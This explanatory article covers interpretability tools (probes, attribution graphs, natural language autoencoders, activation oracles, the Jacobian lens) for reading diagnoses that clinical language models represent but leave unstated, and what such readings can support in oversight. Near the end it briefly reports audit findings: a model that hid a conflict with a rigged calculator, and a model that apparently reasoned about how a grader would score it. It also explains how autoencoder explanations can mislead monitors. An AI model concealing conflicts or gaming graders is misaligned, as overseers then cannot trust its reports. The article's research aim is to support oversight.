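# Reading a Clinical AI Model's Unstated Diagnoses for Oversight

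## What an unstated diagnosis is and who might want to read it

ChatGPT and most AI tools that answer clinicians' questions run on large language models, which write their answers one word or word-piece at a time. The model produces each piece through a long numerical calculation, and researchers have learned to read parts of it. When the question concerns a patient, they sometimes find an unstated hypothesis, which is a diagnosis that the model represents internally while working on the case but leaves out of its answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described one in 2025, in a case of suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. If such readings are reliable, they might help people who oversee clinical AI.

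Clinicians have taken up these tools quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* covers 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. They sent it 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, of which 13.9%, or about 38 million, were about diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of US physicians said they used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reports that by November more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, were using AI daily. Patients use AI too. According to the Pew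 Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose.

The models' diagnoses are often good. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten commercial models the records of real inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of specialists set the reference diagnoses for 300 cases. All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses the ward doctors had recorded. Three language models, calibrated against the specialists, did most of the scoring, so the margins call for some caution. The ten models date from 2025, and today's are stronger. The ward notes also commonly lacked a structured differential diagnosis.

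### A man with chest pain

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ranked by likelihood and by the danger of missing them. For example, a 24-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, sharp pain on the right side of his chest that gets worse when he breathes in. He has probably strained a muscle, but he might have an infection or inflammation of the lung's lining, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and chest wall), or a blood clot in the lung's arteries.

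In a hypothetical group of 100 such men, 80 have a strained muscle, 16 an infection or inflammation, 3 a collapsed lung and 1 a clot. These are pretest probabilities, the chances before anyone orders a test. A doctor who always answers "muscle" is right 80 times but sends home four men with something that can kill them. So the doctor keeps a collapsed lung on the list because it is dangerous, even though a 3% chance alone would not justify it, until a chest X-ray, which takes minutes, rules it out.

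Suppose a model answers, "Most likely a muscle strain. Rest and take a painkiller." A reader cannot tell from this whether the model's internal computation contained a strong trace of "collapsed lung" or none at all. The doctor could ask the model for its full differential, which is easier than reading its internals, so any internal reading has to improve on what asking provides.

### From text to activations

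The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available model that Basu, Patel and colleagues studied in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), each list has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers. A layer does two things. Its attention component carries information between positions in the text, so that "sharp", "right side" and "breathes in" can bear on one another. Its second component, a small network called an MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the list that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

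$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention step. These lists are the activations. After the last layer the model multiplies the final list by a fixed matrix, which gives a score to every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

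A single number in such a list seldom represents only one concept, and it may be high for several that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore search for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable concept. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found features that respond to hospital discharge notes about one organ system and hardly ever to sentences about geography or sport.

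A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from the activations. To build one for collapsed lung, they run the model on many cases whose true diagnosis they know, save the list of activations $h$ at some layer, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for patients with a collapsed lung and low for the rest. Training the probe does not change the model. A careful team also fits the probe to random labels, because a probe flexible enough to fit those could fit the real labels even if the activations did not encode the diagnosis.

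Four measures recur in this literature:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom a test flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged.
- Predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (positive) or of unflagged patients who do not (negative).
- AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

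Basu and colleagues report a "53-percentage-point gap" by subtracting the 45% sensitivity of a model's written answers from the 0.982 AUROC of a probe on the same model. A gap surely exists, but this subtraction does not measure it, because AUROC measures ranking without setting a threshold and so is not on the same scale as sensitivity.

Predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 30 of 1,000 men with our patient's pain have a collapsed lung, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 27 of them and 97 men without one, so 22% of its flags are correct.

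### Four claims that sound alike

A good probe result supports the claim that a diagnosis can be decoded from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the diagnosis to produce its answer, compares it with rival diagnoses, or assigns it a probability. Each of those claims needs its own evidence, and a study of chest X-rays shows how much the claims can differ.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models that take an image and a written question whether X-rays showed a collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" every time, both on 432 images in which a radiologist had outlined the collapse and on 432 with no collapse. Yet a probe on the models' activations at the point of answering could separate the two groups moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.746 for HuatuoGPT and 0.716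 for Qwen.

The models' answer never varied, so whatever their activations held about the collapse did not change it. On a different set of X-rays, Qwen's relative preference for "yes" over "no" ranked positives above negatives with an AUROC of 0.586, so a faint trace of the information reached the output score but never changed the answer. To establish that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can delete the probe's direction from the activations, copy it in from another patient's case, or add to it while the model runs, which is called steering, and then see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer after deletion does not prove the information is unused, since the model may carry a second copy elsewhere. The opposite mistake, assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can decode, is probably more common. *Decodability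 is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe relies on with the features whose disturbance most affects a model's true-or-false verdicts, and found that many of the probe's features had little effect on the verdict.

Weighing diagnoses against each other requires still more. The X-ray question named only a collapsed lung, so there was no other finding to weigh it against. For the man with chest pain, weighing would mean that evidence for a clot reduces the influence of "muscle strain" on the answer, or that suppressing one candidate diagnosis inside the model strengthens another. High scores on probes for both conditions would not show this, because the activations could represent both without either affecting the other, as might happen if the note only mentioned that his mother once had a clot.

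The word "probability" causes the most confusion, because a probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the model's probability but comes from the probe. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) shows that the model's own log-odds for one answer word over another are very nearly the dot product of its final activations with a direction fixed in training. A probe uses the same activations with a different direction, which researchers have fitted to recorded outcomes. So a probe can report 70% for a patient when the model's own probability for that patient is close to zero. In the X-ray study, Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 0.026 for images that did show a collapse, and over a balanced set it was 97.6% confident and right half the time. The model's number is still the probability of a word, and it matches the frequency of a disease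 only if the model is well calibrated.

It is also unclear what the probe decoded. Many patients in Kale and Bajwa's first image set already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung. When they limited the positive images to the 92 without a visible drain, the AUROC for both failing models fell below 0.5. A probe could still rely on drains in the radiologist-outlined images, which Kale and Bajwa regard as the decisive test, because an outline confirms the collapse but does not remove the drains. Written notes have the same problem, since a line about blood thinners shows that somebody already suspected a clot. *Before the Choice* (2026) explains that in a deterministic model the input determines the activations, so they reorganise the information in the input without adding to it. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a classifier that takes the patient's note as input.

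### Three uses, and who would need access

The treating clinician could see the reading as a line beside the model's answer, such as "collapsed lung, represented but not mentioned". She would not need access to the model's internals, but the software running the model would need it on every query and would have to produce the reading within seconds. The company hosting the model would therefore have to compute the reading or release the activations. A display that listed every faint trace would be useless in an emergency department, and a persuasive one could invite automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence.

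An automatic monitor avoids the crowded screen by having a probe score each case in the background and send those above a threshold to a human reviewer. Whoever operates the model needs ongoing access to its activations, and the reviewers need patience, because at the rates in the chest-pain example nearly four in five flags would be false. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports on probes that flag wrong answers to medical questions. The probes beat two basic measures taken from the output by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, but they only matched the method of asking the model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes". That method needs only the probabilities of output words, which some commercial interfaces return, and no access to the model's internals.

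The remaining use is an audit, in which a regulator's examiners could run test cases through a model before approval, or an expert could rerun one patient's case after harm. They would need the weights (the numbers set by training) of the exact version in use on the day, and the full input and output text. Nobody has to store the activations at the time if the developer keeps the old version, since running the same text through the same weights produces them again. Researchers disagree about how much such an audit could settle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold that for a model in use as a medical device, evaluating the internals is as necessary as evaluating the answers. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage but consider it improper to judge a model's safety from probe results.

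A hospital that uses a closed model through an interface can do none of this alone, because it can only send text and get text back. Bassett and colleagues were in the same position and did not have the full weights of any of their ten models. The hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, or it can negotiate for readings that the vendor computes and the hospital cannot check. Researchers face the same limit. Kale and Bajwa probed models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked with open models of 4 to 30 billion. It is unknown how far such findings apply to the strongest closed models.

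For a reading to improve anyone's care by way of the model's own reasoning, a whole chain has to hold:

1. The hypothesis is present in the activations.
2. Someone can read it reliably, in new patients and in differently worded notes.
3. The model uses it in producing the answer.
4. The reading is informative beyond the output, including what the model would say if asked.
5. It helps the person who sees it to decide better.
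6. The arrangement is workable under medical regulation and liability law.

The claim that an unstated diagnosis is present in the model's activations is the easiest of these to believe. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier probing work and concludes that activations hold information that next-token predictions do not show. How much more must be proven depends on the purpose. A monitor can do its job even if the model never uses the hypothesis, as long as the score picks out patients who are in danger. An expert who tells a court that the model considered a collapsed lung and passed over it also needs proof that the model used and weighed that hypothesis.

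## Readings of single cases

The preeclampsia case comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model a short description of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers then asked the model which one other symptom to ask her about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both recognised signs of preeclampsia.

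Features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active before the model answered, although the word never appears in the prompt. The model then wrote in its rationale that the presentation "strongly suggests preeclampsia", so a reader could have learned the diagnosis without special tools. A group of features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts was also active, and this is a better example of an unstated hypothesis because no such disorder appears in the published rationale.

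### Building an attribution graph

To find out how the features affected one another, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. They first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of the model under study. At layer $\ell$ it takes the activations $x^\ell$ and computes the strength of each feature:

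$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves on the order of a hundred active features at each token. These features, together with those from earlier layers, then add up to an imitation of the MLP's output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the MLP's real output, and penalises using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

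Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to label, but it is only a rough copy of the original. On a small 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. So for each prompt they study, the researchers correct the copy by adding "error nodes" that supply whatever it missed and by fixing the attention patterns at their values in the original run. The corrected copy then gives the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

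With attention fixed, the direct influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. In a made-up example, pregnancy features contribute 4 to a preeclampsia feature, blood pressure features contribute 2 and liver enzyme features contribute 0.5. The total is 6.5, and most of it comes from the pregnancy features.

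Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm removes the less important parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers sort them by hand into groups such as "preeclampsia".

The finished graph omits some things a reviewer would want to know. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. And because attention is fixed, the graph shows how information travelled from "162/98" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that reading. The missing explanation hardly matters in a case of a few lines, but a reviewer of a forty-page hospital record may mainly want to know why the model did not attend to one abnormal result.

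### From pregnancy to visual disturbances

In the graph for the pregnant woman, the features for pregnancy contributed by far the most to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure. Features for pain, headache and liver tests added little. This order makes clinical sense because preeclampsia is a blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. But a single graph cannot show whether the model would suspect preeclampsia in almost any pregnant woman with abdominal pain.

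Features for biliary disorders, including cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and cholestasis (impaired bile flow), were also active. The preeclampsia features helped activate features for other signs of the disease, including the two that became the model's most likely answers.

The graph describes the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main claim on Claude itself. They suppressed the preeclampsia features and let the model continue. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in biliary disease.

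The answer changed when the preeclampsia features were suppressed, which is good evidence that they helped cause the original answer. The evidence that the biliary features produced the new answer, "decreased appetite", is weaker, because people lose their appetite in many illnesses. Testing this would require suppressing the biliary features as well and seeing whether that answer disappeared. If the biliary features grew stronger during the first suppression, that would be a sign that the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. The researchers describe only the first suppression.

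*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical reading of the case, draws the bolder conclusion that it can warrant "local" trust in the model, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. It argues that if the model were merely repeating medical text, the connections should run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", but they run through a diagnosis instead. The argument against mere repetition is persuasive, but even local trust seems generous on the evidence of one patient, since the same type of case includes women whose preeclampsia looks quite different.

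### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues published graphs for three similar prompts. The clearest one is for a prompt about a 24-year-old woman with a fever, confusion, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Features for neck stiffness activated features for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and the meningitis features raised the probability of the model's answer, a question about a rash.

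Another patient, a 35-year-old woman, had developed a severe headache at the gym, much worse than her usual ones. The model asked about neck stiffness and explained that it could point to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The graph fits that explanation, since headache features activated haemorrhage features, which in turn promoted the word "neck". But features for symptoms of meningitis also became active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. The haemorrhage features helped to activate them, instead of the two diagnoses being weighed against each other, perhaps only because medical texts often mention them together. If a screen had shown the doctor "meningitis, represented but not mentioned", she might have pursued a diagnosis that the model had merely associated with haemorrhage.

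The last patient is a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue, growing breathlessness and ankles that swell by evening. The model asked about chest pain. Its heart failure features received input from the swelling and the breathlessness, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, also favoured this question, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms, so the graph does little to explain why they were active.

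In its rationale, the model wrote that chest pain would raise the suspicion of an acute and possibly life-threatening condition. A written rationale may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether danger had played any part. They also could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis. An audit that cannot detect whether danger counts has a serious gap for clinical use, because a differential diagnosis should include dangerous conditions as well as likely ones. A collapsed lung, for example, stays on the list for the young man with chest pain because it is dangerous.

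The researchers call these examples simple, with "textbook" symptoms. They add that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less clinically sound than others, and that the study does not justify trusting medical answers without an expert.

### Translating activations into text

Reading an attribution graph takes training and patience. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool whose output is ordinary English.

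A natural language autoencoder consists of two further-trained copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a list of activations $h$, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to compute the activations from it. The two train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

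$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

$\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The hope is that a text from which one can rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activations $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

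The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text stays readable mainly because both copies are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and because training penalises the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

The explanations can be very useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the first Russian word appeared, the explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's staff to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanations also have some causal connection to the model's behavior. The researchers edited one to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The rhyme changed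 about half the time.

But the explanations also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean royal records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the explanations for themes and distrusting single details.

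### Right organ, wrong disease

A tool that gets the theme of a diagnosis right but the specifics wrong is a problem in medicine, because the conditions on a differential diagnosis usually resemble one another and the doctor most needs help telling them apart. Suppose the model represents a collapsed lung in the young man with chest pain, and the explanation reads "sudden lung problem, probably a clot". A doctor who relied on that detail might start blood thinners, which do nothing for a collapsed lung and make it riskier to insert a chest drain.

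A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the verbaliser's text names the right diagnosis. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and whatever separates two lung diseases could lie in that part. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out misleading text. If a verbaliser always wrote "clot" for a collapsed lung and "collapsed lung" for a clot, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but every reader would be misled.

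To test how much an autoencoder's explanations help a reader choose between similar accounts, Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each of 96 conversations with one open model and 93 with another, then altered one or two claims in each to make fluent false ones. A language model ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's explanation. On a scale where shuffled explanations score 0% and perfect ranking scores 100%, it scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. When it could read the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100%. The explanations worked much better for an easier task, identifying which conversation they came from, with scores of 58 to 74% for the first model. These were everyday conversations, so the result applies to diagnoses only by analogy, though a case summary that says "clot" also differs from one that says "collapsed lung" by about one claim.

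Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the explanations from four publicly released autoencoders into individual claims and checked each against the source text. For each autoencoder, the source contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly said the passage was about a real name but gave three wrong names. When the team trained new autoencoders on three open models, invented claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude.

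The 75% figure needs care when applied to unstated diagnoses. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it, and a hypothesis the model leaves unstated is often not stated in the patient's note either. "Collapsed lung" might therefore count as an invention even if the model did represent it. A doctor still cannot check the explanations against the note, because a real hidden hypothesis and an invented one would look the same. To tell them apart, someone has to probe the activations, or suppress the supposed diagnosis and see what changes.

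Researchers are trying to reduce these inventions. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task to reward finer distinctions, and inventions then increased less during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which a language model judge rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward also covers only claims the judge can verify, which excludes claims about a model's hidden hypothesis.

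In their study, the open model Qwen3-8B was better at naming a writer's native language, or the period of a book, when it read the autoencoder's explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. So the activations held knowledge that the model could not report when asked. One would hope to find the same in a clinical model. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did far better than Qwen. A hospital may therefore catch more missed diagnoses by getting a second opinion from a better model than by reading the internals of a weaker one.

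### Questioning the activations

An autoencoder writes about whatever helps reconstruction, whereas a doctor usually has a particular question. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. The target model reads a prompt, and the researchers save its activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle gets a separate prompt with ten placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the saved activations $h$ to the oracle's own activations $r$:

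$$\tilde{r} = r + s\,\lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The strength $s$ is normally 1. The formula rescales $h$ to the length of $r$ without changing its direction, so that the oracle receives values in the range it was trained on. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

Torrielli and colleagues used a guessing game to find out when such answers can be trusted. Each of twenty copies of a model was trained to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. Since the word appears nowhere in the text, the oracle can do better than chance only by using the activations. The team tested four oracles and five ways of assigning confidence to each answer, with 6,000 samples per combination.

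The method that works best on every oracle needs a list of possible answers. It forces the oracle to answer with each of the 20 candidate words in turn, compares the probabilities the oracle assigns, and picks the word with the highest. In the table below, AUROC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from the list | AUROC, choosing from the list | AUROC, confidence written as a number |
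|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.940 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.922 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.959 | 0.531 |

Asking the Gemma-2-9B oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless because it output "100" almost every time. Without a list of candidates, the most reliable approach was to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer appeared.

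The list method suits medicine fairly well because a doctor can usually write down the main candidates. But the probabilities must add up to 100% over the list, so some diagnosis will rank highest even if the model represents none of them. The method also cannot identify a disease that nobody listed, which is the diagnosis a reviewer would most want to know about. Torrielli and colleagues regard the case without a list as the hardest and the most important for auditing.

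The game is also simpler than a diagnosis because each model had one secret, while a clinical model may represent four diseases at once. A score of 70% for "collapsed lung" would describe the model's activations, not the probability that the patient has a collapsed lung.

A further problem, which the game avoids by design, is that an oracle may make the diagnosis itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three known faults of these tools: false answers, answers too vague to check, and "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the original text and answers from that. An oracle that recovers "30 weeks pregnant, blood pressure 162/98" can diagnose preeclampsia whether or not the target model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for their verbaliser, which is also a full language model and could infer more than the activations contain. As with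 a probe, a fair test would compare the oracle with a model that has only the patient's note.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic presented the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes activations from the middle of the model and estimates which words they would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It needs no second language model, so it has no outside medical knowledge to add.

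The calculation starts with a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one context:

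$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read a new case, they multiply its activations by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's normal output step, with its fixed matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

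The preeclampsia case has the same form, with clues, an unspoken intermediate and an answer that depends on it. The lens study adds a success rate. On 50 prompts of this kind, the exchange produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All three models are more capable than the one in the preeclampsia study.

The most obvious limitation for diagnoses is that the basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a word such as "cholecystitis" probably takes several. The researchers describe extensions for longer terms. Barez and colleagues also point out that the lens works best within a certain range of layers.

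A word in the lens may also have no effect on the task at hand. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked for. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the replacement.

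A model can also use information that the lens does not show. Claude could continue a text with line breaks in about the right places, which requires some record of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens until Claude was asked about the number of characters. If diagnoses behave the same way, a model asked only about treatment could rely on a diagnosis that the lens would show only when someone asked for the diagnosis.

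It is not clear how well the method transfers to other models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested it on two small models from 2019 and reports that the older logit lens, which applies the output step directly and omits $J_\ell$, did better at 33 of 34 layers. Results from models that small are weak evidence about Claude, but a hospital that wanted to use the method on an open model of its own would have to test it on that model first.

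### How far one case goes

The suppression test in the preeclampsia study is still the clearest clinical result of this kind. It showed that a diagnosis absent from the prompt was present in the model's activations and helped produce the answer. This establishes the first and third links in the chain set out earlier, but only for one patient and one wording of her case.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and Anthropic has since applied these tools to much stronger models. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. Using the less demanding method to find a hypothesis and a more rigorous one to check it seems sensible for clinical audits too. Bazzani and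 Mossing report that auditors of Claude Opus 4.8 used autoencoders to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about how a grader would mark its work, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. These audits were designed to detect deception and awareness of being tested, and they do not show how today's models represent a patient's possible diagnoses.

We cannot estimate from single cases how often a reading would succeed. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among the successes. Even if they had picked their four patients at random, four successes would prove little, because a method that works half the time would succeed on all four one time in sixteen.

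Showing that a diagnosis was absent is harder still. A graph omits whatever its features fail to capture, and the words in the Jacobian lens account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. Autoencoders usually read one layer, and Bazzani and Mossing found that their autoencoder revealed some secret words more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. So if a reading of the young man's case contained no trace of a collapsed lung, an expert could not conclude that the model had failed to represent one. To conclude that, the expert would need a method with a known miss rate, and measuring a miss rate requires many patients whose diagnoses are already known.

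## Decoding experiments over many clinical cases

Measuring a miss rate requires far too many patients to study one graph at a time. For large sets of cases, researchers use simpler methods that find one direction in the activations for each condition and score every patient along it. The main clinical experiment of this kind used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. The method distinguished the patients' conditions fairly well, but only by organ system, which is a much broader category than a disease. Discharge summaries also commonly name the diagnosis.

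### Three ways to find a direction

A logistic probe takes the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ described earlier and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise a few hundred patients.

The difference-of-means direction needs no training. Researchers average the activations of the patients with the condition and subtract the average for everyone else:

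$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

A new patient's score is $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, the distance that the activations extend along this direction.

The third instrument starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, give the general form. An encoder turns the activations $h_t$ at each token into features $z_t$, a decoder turns the features back into an approximation $\hat{h}_t$, and training minimises

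$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. To get a direction for a condition $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the difference between the average features of the two groups and decode it with the decoder's matrix:

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{z}_{\text{with}} - \bar{z}_{\text{without}})$$

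Since the decoder is linear, $v_C$ equals the difference between the two groups' average reconstructions. This is the plain difference of means, minus whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

### From four scores to a ranked list

Suppose a team has trained a separate logistic probe for each of the four candidate diagnoses in the young man with chest pain. In each training set, half the patients had the condition. His activations give these made-up scores:

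| Diagnosis | Score $w \cdot h + b$ | Probe output | Corrected for how common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 1.4 | 80% | 94% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.2 | 55% | 4% |
| Infection or inflammation | −0.4 | 40% | 11% |
| Clot | −2.0 | 12% | 0.1% |

The last column uses the pretest probabilities from the group of 100 men. For a collapsed lung, an output of 55% means odds of about 1.2 to 1. The training set had even odds, but the real odds are 3 to 97, so the corrected odds are 1.2 × 3/97, which is a probability of about 4%.

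Sorting by the probe output puts a collapsed lung second. But the outputs add up to 187%, because the four probes are separate and their outputs don't have to sum to 100%. If the team makes them sum to 100% with the usual softmax formula, the collapsed lung gets 20%. The same activations can yield 55%, 20% or 4% for a collapsed lung, depending on the researchers' choices, and the model itself assigned none of these probabilities.

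The correction also moves infection above collapsed lung. This change would not show up in AUROC, which compares different patients on one disease. A differential ranks the possible diseases for a single patient, so four probes with excellent AUROCs can still produce a badly ordered list.

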